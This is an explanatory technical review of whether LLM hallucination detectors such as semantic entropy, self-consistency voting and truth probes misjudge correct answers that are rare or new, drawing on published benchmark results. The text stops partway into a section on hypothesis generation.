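# Do hallucination detectors recognise correct answers that are new or unusual?

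## The three signals and what makes an answer novel

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Some of its output is fluent but false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucination. Because false answers read much like true ones, several research groups have built hallucination detectors, which examine a model's output, or the computation behind it, and return a score for how likely the output is to be made up. An application can use this score to withhold its riskiest answers, attach a warning to them or send them to a person for checking.

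Researchers developed these detectors mostly on questions with known answers, such as trivia, school arithmetic and biomedical facts, because someone has to mark the answers right or wrong. But language models now also propose hypotheses, prove theorems and comment on recent events. The correct answer in these tasks may be one that the model seldom gives or that nobody has written down before. If a detector wrongly flags such an answer as a likely hallucination, the user may lose the output that would have been hardest to find elsewhere. How often this happens depends on what the detectors' scores measure.

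Two common signals, semantic entropy and self-consistency, compare a model's repeated answers to the same question. Truth probes instead use the model's internal activations as it processes a statement.

### How a model samples answers, and why it invents some of them

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a low temperature, the answers are nearly identical every time. At temperature 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and ten runs of one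 question can produce several different answers.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination statistically. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the distribution of a huge body of text. Any such model can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements, less two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. The classifier does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but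 birthdays follow no pattern. Where the classifier can do no better than chance, it is wrong about half the time, so the lower bound on the model's error rate approaches 100%. A corollary is that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. They argue that later training does not eliminate hallucination because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

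This account also matters for unusual correct answers, because a model guesses about facts that its training data barely covers, and some of its guesses are right. If one of the three dates had been Kalai's birthday, the three answers would have been just as spread out.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A confabulating model sometimes gives the correct answer, a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

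1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples at temperature 1.
2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. The comparison takes the question into account, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges the entailment. A new answer joins an existing group or starts its own.
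3. **Compute the entropy.** Each group gets a probability p, the summed probability of the answers in it, rescaled so that all groups together add up to one. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ p log p.

Without the grouping step, the entropy would also rise when a model phrases one answer in many ways. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant sets p to the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this variant performs about as well.

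Suppose, with the discrete variant, that ten answers to the sotorasib question split into five for KRAS G12C, three for KRAS G12D and two for EGFR, another protein that cancer drugs target. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with one meaning would give zero, and ten with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. An application sets a threshold somewhere in this range and treats anything above it as a warning.

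If the groups traded places, with five answers for G12D, three for EGFR and only two for the correct G12C, the entropy would still be 1.03, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not their content. The score applies to the question as a whole and does not indicate which answer is right. Accordingly, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) defines semantic entropy for a prompt. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one group of researchers uses "confidence" for a score that concerns a prompt together with a particular answer, and "uncertainty" for a score that does not depend on the answer. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) also measures the two separately.

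Long texts are a partial exception, because there an outlier does get a worse score. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each paragraph into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy of those three plus the original claim. A claim that all three new answers repeat gets zero, while a claim that none of them repeats gets at least 0.56 nats, even if it is true.

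High entropy can have causes other than ignorance. In one example from the *Nature* study, a model correctly dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1 October 1998, but some of its other samples gave only the year. A full date entails its year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Questions with several good answers cause a similar problem on a larger scale. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that an ambiguous or open question can draw answers that differ in meaning but are all adequate.

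The opposite failure is missing a wrong answer that the model gives every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release (2024). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the research group OATML, lists other gaps, including models whose training does not carry over to a new setting. According to the post, the method also takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, though Ciosek and colleagues later matched the original's detection quality with 59% of the samples.

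### Self-consistency

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem many times and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. With 40 samples per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method rests on their hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

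They also noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlates strongly with accuracy, and proposed using that share to estimate the model's uncertainty, which made the voting method usable as a detector. The original method needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, because it has to count them. Extending it to free text requires a test of whether two answers agree, such as the two-way entailment used in semantic entropy.

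Unlike semantic entropy, the share can score a single answer. In the sotorasib example with the groups swapped, the wrong answer G12D gets a confidence of 0.5 and the correct answer G12C gets 0.2, so no threshold can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one. A correct answer that is rare among the samples gets a low score by definition. The method therefore does well only to the extent that such answers are uncommon, which is far from assured on hard questions.

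### Truth probes

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and estimates whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, set out the standard recipe for a linear one. They begin with simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They pass each statement through a model, in their main experiments Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each. At a chosen layer they record the activations h at the final token, the full stop, because by then the model has been able to combine information from the whole sentence. From h they subtract the average over the training statements, and they fit a logistic regression:

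p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ is the average and w is a list of weights, one per activation. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, so the literature calls it a truth direction. Applying the same expression to a new statement gives a number between 0 and 1. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses an even simpler probe, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Researchers then test the probe on statements they held back. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) held back a fifth of its data and found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

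*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explores one possible reason why a text predictor would encode truth: true statements tend to occur near other true statements, so encoding whether the last sentence was true would help to predict the next one. The experiments use small models with one to three layers and artificial texts in which two statements are either both true or both false.

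A probe finds whatever separates the two sets of labels, which may not be truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing something the model already encodes. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B were almost perfect on plain statements about cities. On negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so what a probe measures depends partly on the layer.

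The probes described so far classify statements that researchers supply. Others are trained on a model's own answers, each labelled right or wrong. Some of these use the activations at the answer. Others use only the activations at the prompt, before the model has answered, so their score applies to the question, as with semantic entropy. A probe that uses the activations at the answer does not count how often that answer occurs, so it could in principle rate a correct answer highly even if the model seldom gives it. However, training these probes requires labelled examples, which come from questions whose answers people already know.

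### The model's own estimate: P(True)

Another method is to ask the model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and measured the probability that the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). Later work often divides P(True) by the combined probability of the two options, as *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does, to exclude the probability given to other tokens.

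Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, meaning that its values did not match the actual frequency of correct answers; typical samples got something near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples helped, as did showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them, at least for short answers. Kadavath and colleagues remark that showing the samples resembles self-consistency, and both methods do use information about which answer is common. They also specify that the model evaluates answers against accepted truth in the wider world, "i.e. according to humans", which does not yet exist for an answer that is new to people.

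### How well the signals detect errors

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google Search queries and elementary arithmetic. They drew 400 test questions from each set and withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes with them to study. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters gave one-sentence answers, and GPT-4 marked them against reference answers. For each question, they tested an answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as a stand-in for the model's best attempt, and used the entropy of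 ten other samples as its risk score. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on.

These figures count every wrong answer as a target, including the consistent mistakes that the method cannot detect, so they understate how well it catches confabulations specifically. They are less informative about novelty, because every question in these five sets came with a reference answer, whereas the study's stated goal is a method that works even for questions "to which humans might not know the answer". The study establishes that semantic entropy also works on questions for which nobody tuned the detector.

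More recent comparisons are less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models, using one protocol and five samples per question. The table gives AUROC averaged over its question-answering datasets. SelfCheckGPT measures whether other samples support the main answer, so it resembles self-consistency applied to free text. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the answer's wording. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True), and SAPLMA is a probe trained on activations from questions and answers.

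| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy ranks last in all four columns, even behind perplexity, which needs no extra samples. On mathematics problems with the two Llama models, it scores barely above chance, at 0.509 and 0.516.

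There is no single figure for how good any of these detectors is, so it would be rash to conclude that the method has failed. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.752 and 0.884 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and a probe that reads the prompt scored between 0.750 and 0.888. The study used four small models, including Llama-3.2-3B, which is also in the table, and which detector was better depended on the model. Li and colleagues average over a wider mix of tasks, including multiple choice, and either the mix or the smaller number of samples may explain part of the gap. The weakest result comes from *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which found that semantic entropy rated correct answers as riskier than wrong ones, though on only 600 answers from very small models.

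A detector can have a high AUROC and still misjudge every unusual correct answer. Suppose 5% of the correct answers in a test set are unusual. If a detector ranks each of these as riskier than every wrong answer, and ranks everything else perfectly, its AUROC is 0.95.

### Three senses of "novel"

An answer can be novel in three different ways, and a detector may react to one and not to another.

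An answer can be rare among the model's own samples. This rarity is specific to one model and one question, and anyone who can query the model can measure it. KRAS G12C is rare in this sense if it appears in two of ten sampled answers, although pharmacologists have known it for years.

An answer can be novel because it is absent from the model's training data. The clearest case is an event after the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. A private person's birthday may be another, even if their family knows it. Absence is hard to prove when outsiders cannot search the training data. It is also a matter of degree, because a model can work out some answers it has not seen. For example, Poulis and colleagues test the statement (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. That exact line may appear nowhere in a model's training data, but a model that has learned arithmetic can work it out, which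 it could not do for a birthday.

Finally, an answer can be new to people, for example when a model proves a theorem that no mathematician had proved. No reference answer exists in that case, so someone has to check the work itself.

An answer can be novel in one of these senses but not in another. A model might find the same new proof in nine runs out of ten, so its answers agree and semantic entropy stays low. Last week's election result is familiar to millions of people but missing from the training data. Detectors that compare samples respond only to rarity among those samples, so an answer that is new to people or absent from the training data affects them only if it also makes the model's answers vary.

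Whether a correct new answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative to their own definition, in which a hallucination is any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. The two definitions are interchangeable for their proof because they assume the training text contains no errors, so a false claim can't be grounded in it. But a true claim can also be ungrounded, so the alternative definition could count a correct discovery as a hallucination.

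### Truth, confidence and typicality

A detector's score might follow truth, confidence (how firmly the model settles on one answer), or typicality (how closely a statement resembles the model's training text). On easy factual questions, all three coincide. For example, it is true that Paris is the capital of France, a model will give that answer in every sample, and the training text repeats it many times. A detector that followed any one of the three would do well on such questions, and a reader could not tell from its AUROC which one it followed.

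Semantic entropy and self-consistency are designed to measure confidence, so they track truth only to the extent that a model is more consistent when it is right. The main worry with probes is that they may detect how typical a text is instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found that, for plain statements about which country a city is in, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text. A probe trained only on those statements could therefore succeed by detecting probable text. Adding "not" to the statements reversed the correlation to −0.63. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

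Confidence and a probe's output can also differ. In the TriviaQA experiments of Phillips and colleagues, the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe's risk score was between 0.34 and 0.54. With one model, Qwen3-4B, many answers had almost zero entropy, some of them right and some wrong, yet the probe's scores for them varied.

The eight cases below were chosen because truth, confidence and typicality disagree in them, and only such cases can show which of the three a detector follows. Hard exam questions are a natural place to start, since on these a model may usually give the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one.

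## Majority votes on hard science and mathematics questions

Self-consistency is usually called a majority vote, even when the winning answer appears in fewer than half of the samples. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the vote discards the correct answer from the other attempts, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain.

### When more samples make the answer worse

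Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, put a number on this. Suppose that each sample gives the right answer with probability p_right and a particular wrong answer with a higher probability, p_wrong. With N independent samples, the chance that the vote picks the right answer is at most

exp(−N(√p_wrong − √p_right)²).

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. The square roots of these probabilities are about 0.707 and 0.447, and the square of their difference is about 0.0675. With 64 samples, the chance that the majority vote is right is at most e^(−4.32), or about 1.3%, compared with 20% for a single sample. The actual chance is roughly 0.1% by a normal approximation.

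The bound can be derived by scoring each sample +1 if it is right, −1 if it gives the leading wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The right answer can win only if the total score, S, is at least zero. For any positive t, the probability of this is at most the average value of e^(tS), which for independent samples equals (p_right·e^t + p_wrong·e^(−t) + 1 − p_right − p_wrong)^N. This expression is smallest when e^t = √(p_wrong/p_right), where it becomes (1 − (√p_wrong − √p_right)²)^N. The bound follows because 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x).

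By the same theorem, if the right answer is the most likely one, the probability that the vote picks it approaches 1 as N grows. With only two possible answers, the right one must therefore have more than half of the probability, a threshold that Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, identifies with Condorcet's jury theorem. With many possible answers, it can win with much less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose errors are scattered. If the other 70% splits evenly over seven wrong answers, a vote of 128 samples is right more than 99% of the time. A correct answer can therefore be rare among the samples and still win the vote, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer.

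### Graduate science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64 samples. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. It still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

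Both results can hold because voting pushes the accuracy on each question towards 0 or 100%. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time on each of three questions and 60% of the time on a fourth, its average accuracy is 22.5%. A vote over very many samples gets the first three wrong and the fourth right, which raises the average to 25% but lowers accuracy on three of the four questions. In Bahuguna's data, the worst-hit question lost 47 points of accuracy with Qwen, while a few questions gained as much as 66.

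The headline percentages need some care because they count a drop from 2% to zero as a loss, just like a drop from 40%. A model that is right only a third of the time will give some wrong answer more often than the right one on most questions, so a high rate of losses is close to what the bound predicts. Llama's accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing. The finding is still solid for these two models, because Bahuguna fixed the predictions in advance and tested them on 151 held-back questions. The loss rates there were 60.3% and 65.6%. Those questions were harder, and voting did not raise Qwen's average on them.

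### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

If some cheap signal showed which questions to vote on, an application could keep the gains and avoid the losses. Bahuguna tried three.

High agreement among the samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right on only 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below its accuracy when less than half of the samples agreed. Bahuguna also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise votes over 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64, so it saved computing without improving the answers.

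Mean token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, averaged over its whole written solution. Qwen's solutions averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the signal almost entirely measured how predictable the prose was. In the subsample that Bahuguna examined, the mean was 0.2232 nats with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, while the answer token alone averaged 0.0536.

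The answer-token margin avoids that dilution. It is the log-probability of the option letter the model writes minus that of the most likely other letter. But almost every sample looks certain by this measure. Even samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already determined the letter by the time the model writes it.

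However, the margin was somewhat informative when all questions were pooled. It exceeded 10 nats in 82.0% of Qwen's correct samples and 76.2% of its incorrect ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.6 to 9.9 percentage points). But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, over the 186 questions that had both, the difference was −1.4 points (interval: −5.0 to 2.1).

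For example, suppose a model gives every answer to an easy question a large margin, including the occasional wrong one, and every answer to a hard question a small margin. Most correct samples come from the easy question, so a large margin correlates with correctness in the pooled data. But the margins don't help anyone choose between two conflicting answers to the hard question, because both are small.

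Ordinary detector tests usually score one answer per question and compare it with answers to other questions, so a detector can get a high AUROC by finding the questions that a model handles badly. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the detector can pick out the one correct answer among ten samples for the same question. Semantic entropy gives all ten the same score, and self-consistency always ranks the most popular answer first.

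Other signals may be better at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna credits the distinction to earlier work by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), in which every confidence signal could do this to some degree. Bahuguna also describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut reasoning texts short and had the model complete them again. The model reached its original answer again more often from correct texts than from incorrect ones, with a per-question AUROC between 0.54 and 0.80. A later section discusses probes on internal activations, which are another candidate.

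Bahuguna has corrected the paper twice, and some of the corrections affect the conclusions:

- The first version concluded that confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this as a general claim after finding the pooled difference in margins, and now leaves the failure of agreement unexplained.
- An ideal rule that knew the best number of samples for each question seemed to add 14 to 17 points over a single sample. The same samples had both chosen that number and scored it, so the achievable gain is more likely 10 to 14 points.
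- The figures for the margin changed slightly, from 6.0 and −1.7 points to the 5.9 and −1.4 above, because the earlier calculation had included samples for which only a lower bound on the margin was available.
- Three of the exploratory questions had also slipped into the held-back set.
- A method for estimating the best number of samples had appeared to work, but the result did not survive a rerun with 20 random seeds.

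The rates at which voting does harm did not change. The margin result comes from Qwen alone. In the planned replication with a second model, a token limit cut off 29% of the answers, and Bahuguna chose not to score the rest.

### Models that reason, and larger models

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Bahuguna tried to test three of these but could not get enough complete answers on a small budget. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, produced no answer within 4,096 tokens.

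Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, went further by using open models. Qwen3's reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi compared the two modes at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five sets of science, mathematics and general questions, with eight samples per question.

Althoubi found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide rose in all ten comparisons, including from 0.609 to 0.744 for the larger model on GPQA Diamond. By itself, this makes voting riskier, because a correct answer is more likely to be outvoted when the wrong answers agree. But reasoning also made the models correct more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. For the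 smaller model on GPQA Diamond, it fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%, so the problem is smaller but still present on hard science questions.

The concentration of errors cannot fully explain Bahuguna's result, although Althoubi presents it as the explanation Bahuguna lacked. Agreement failed for Bahuguna's two models even though they do not reason in this sense.

Giving confident samples more weight in the vote did not help either. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this with eight models and five question sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote agreed with the plain one 98.5% of the time. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability for the answer tokens was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was off but of a wrong answer when it was on.

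Larger models can still give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had drawn from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. With the largest model, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

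Some of these errors may be due to flawed questions, since Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions look ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key. Votes can also agree on a letter because of its position in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the vote accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%, although the confidence intervals overlap because the sample is so small.

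Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for certain answers is enough to produce agreement on wrong answers. They estimated the preference for each question from some runs, simulated independent votes from it, and compared these with the remaining runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, which may account for the rest. For the open models, at least, the vote bound's assumption of independent draws fits the data well.

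*PoTRE* (Kankariya and Arık, 2026) reports results for frontier reasoning models in Google's Gemini 3 family. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Model | Single answer | Vote of 8 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Flash | 35.4 | 39.1 | 37.3 |
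| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.2 | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7 | 22.5 | 28.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

Voting improves accuracy in every row. The large gains on ARC-AGI-2 are partly due to a prompt that lowered the single-answer scores. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 120 puzzles, or 74%. On Humanity's Last Exam the gains are modest, and doubling the number of samples slightly lowered accuracy for two of the three models. As with Bahuguna's averages, a small overall gain can include losses on many individual questions. Bahuguna also cites tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors were highly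 consistent across rewordings of the question. The better models make fewer mistakes, but many of the remaining ones still can't be detected by checking for agreement.

### What agreement is good for

Voting is still a reasonable default. On most test sets, a vote is more accurate than a single answer, and stronger agreement usually goes with better accuracy. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) covers 4,857 combinations of question and random seed, drawn from law, medicine, science and logic. The vote was right 40.9% of the time when the top answers tied, 74.3% when the winner led by at least half of the samples, and 87.4% when all samples agreed. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, agreement had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on a standard set of mathematics problems and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the other four sets, better than most of the detectors in the previous section.

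Voting also does little damage where a model is mostly right. Althoubi found that it overturned the correct answer on such questions at most 0.2% of the time. Stopping sampling once a consensus forms can also save computing. In Ding's simulation, this rule needed 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

A further point in favour of voting is that a correct minority answer may be only a lucky guess. A model guessing at random on four-option questions picks the right letter a quarter of the time. Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly. If the model can answer some questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, it can answer 18.1% of the questions and guesses another 20.5% correctly, so 53% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. No signal computed from the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.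 Even a perfect detector would therefore reach an AUROC of only 0.735, since it would rank the correct answers that weren't guessed above every error, but the lucky guesses no better than chance.

When a detector flags an answer that is correct only by a lucky guess, the usual scoring counts a false flag, but the user has not really lost a discovery. Multiple-choice results therefore exaggerate how much hidden knowledge voting discards. Contest mathematics is a better test because the answer is usually a number or an expression that a model is unlikely to guess by chance.

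### When to overrule the vote

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 such questions from five recent contests. With 16 samples per question, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample had the correct answer 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% interval: 32% to 56%). Voting therefore discarded some correct answers, but in more than half of its failures no sample had the correct answer.

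Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers by one of three methods and replaced the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. They counted how many wrong votes each method corrected and how many right ones it overturned.

Further reasoning by the same model overturned only 1% of votes when five of the eight new samples had to agree, and none when seven had to agree. When the original vote was wrong, the new samples repeated the mistake in 31% of cases and failed to agree on any answer in 60%. One would expect this from sampling the same distribution again.

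Results were better when the model wrote programs to compute the answer and Ma and Zhang ran them. With a threshold of five out of eight, the programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 questions and made 0.7 correct votes wrong. With a threshold of six, they corrected 2.6, about one in eight of the wrong votes, and made no correct votes wrong. The remaining wrong votes often went uncorrected because too few programs produced a usable answer.

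A second model that was more accurate than the first could correct many more votes, 9.0 per 100 questions at a threshold of five. But then there was little reason to keep the first model, because the strongest of the three models reached 84.2% accuracy alone and 83.6% when combined with the weakest. Second models that were less accurate than the first spoiled more votes than they corrected at thresholds of five and six.

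The advantage of programs fits a rule that Aksu derives from Bayes' theorem. If a check accepts right answers at a rate β and wrong answers at a rate α, then the odds that an answer is right are multiplied by β/α when it passes. An answer with a 20% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 4. If it passes a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds become 9 to 4, or about 69%. A correct minority answer can therefore overtake a popular mistake, but only if the check's errors are independent of how the model produced the answer. Code written by the same model only partly meets that condition, because the model may misread the problem in the same way when it writes the program.

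Running the code seems to help. Ma and Zhang executed a set of programs and, separately, asked the model to predict the output of the same programs. Executing them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas the predictions never overturned a vote. The changes involved only five distinct questions, so this is suggestive at best.

Another approach is to train a model to weigh the solutions instead of counting them. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final answer, rewarding it when that answer was correct. On the 2025 AIME, the original model was right 35.7% of the time with one sample and 45.9% with a vote of eight, while the trained aggregator reached 50.0%. At least one of the eight solutions was right in 61.4% of cases. The gains over voting were largest when the leading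 answer had few votes, which is when a correct answer is most likely to be in the minority.

The aggregator's training data included every set of solutions in which the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many in which it was right. The mix matters, because an aggregator trained only on the first kind was hardly better than an untrained one. The method also needs problems whose final answer a program can check, and a proof has no such answer to compare or vote on.

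Recovering correct minority answers also means losing some correct majority answers. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), model debates on 1,754 questions ended in a two-to-one split 686 times, and the lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always siding with the dissenter would therefore do much more harm than good. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a more selective method, which compares the competing lines of reasoning. On problems from the AMC, a high-school mathematics contest, it recovered 81.8% of the correct minority answers but kept only 91.7% of the correct majority ones. If the majority is right on 80 of 100 questions, the method loses about seven of those correct answers, and it can make up for them only if the correct answer is in the minority on at least eight of the other 20 questions.

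Long, multi-step tasks appear to offer the most room to recover correct answers that a majority vote misses. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that GLM-4.7-Flash succeeded on 30.0% of such tasks in a single run, while at least one of eight runs succeeded on 56.1%. A majority vote over the eight runs reached 32.8%, and an aggregator that used the same model to examine the runs reached 47.9%.

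## Generating hypotheses, where many answers can be right

Unlike the exam and contest questions in the previous section, which each had one right answer, a request for a hypothesis can have many, so a correct answer can be outnumbered by other correct answers as well as by mistakes. Suppose a biologist asks a model ten times for a gene that might make a tumour resistant to a certain drug. The model could name ten different genes with a sound argument for each, or ten different genes that are all guesses. In both cases all ten answers differ in meaning, so the semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples. Any threshold that flags the guesses therefore also flags the sound hypotheses. Self-consistency has the same problem, because each answer gets a confidence of 10% in both cases.

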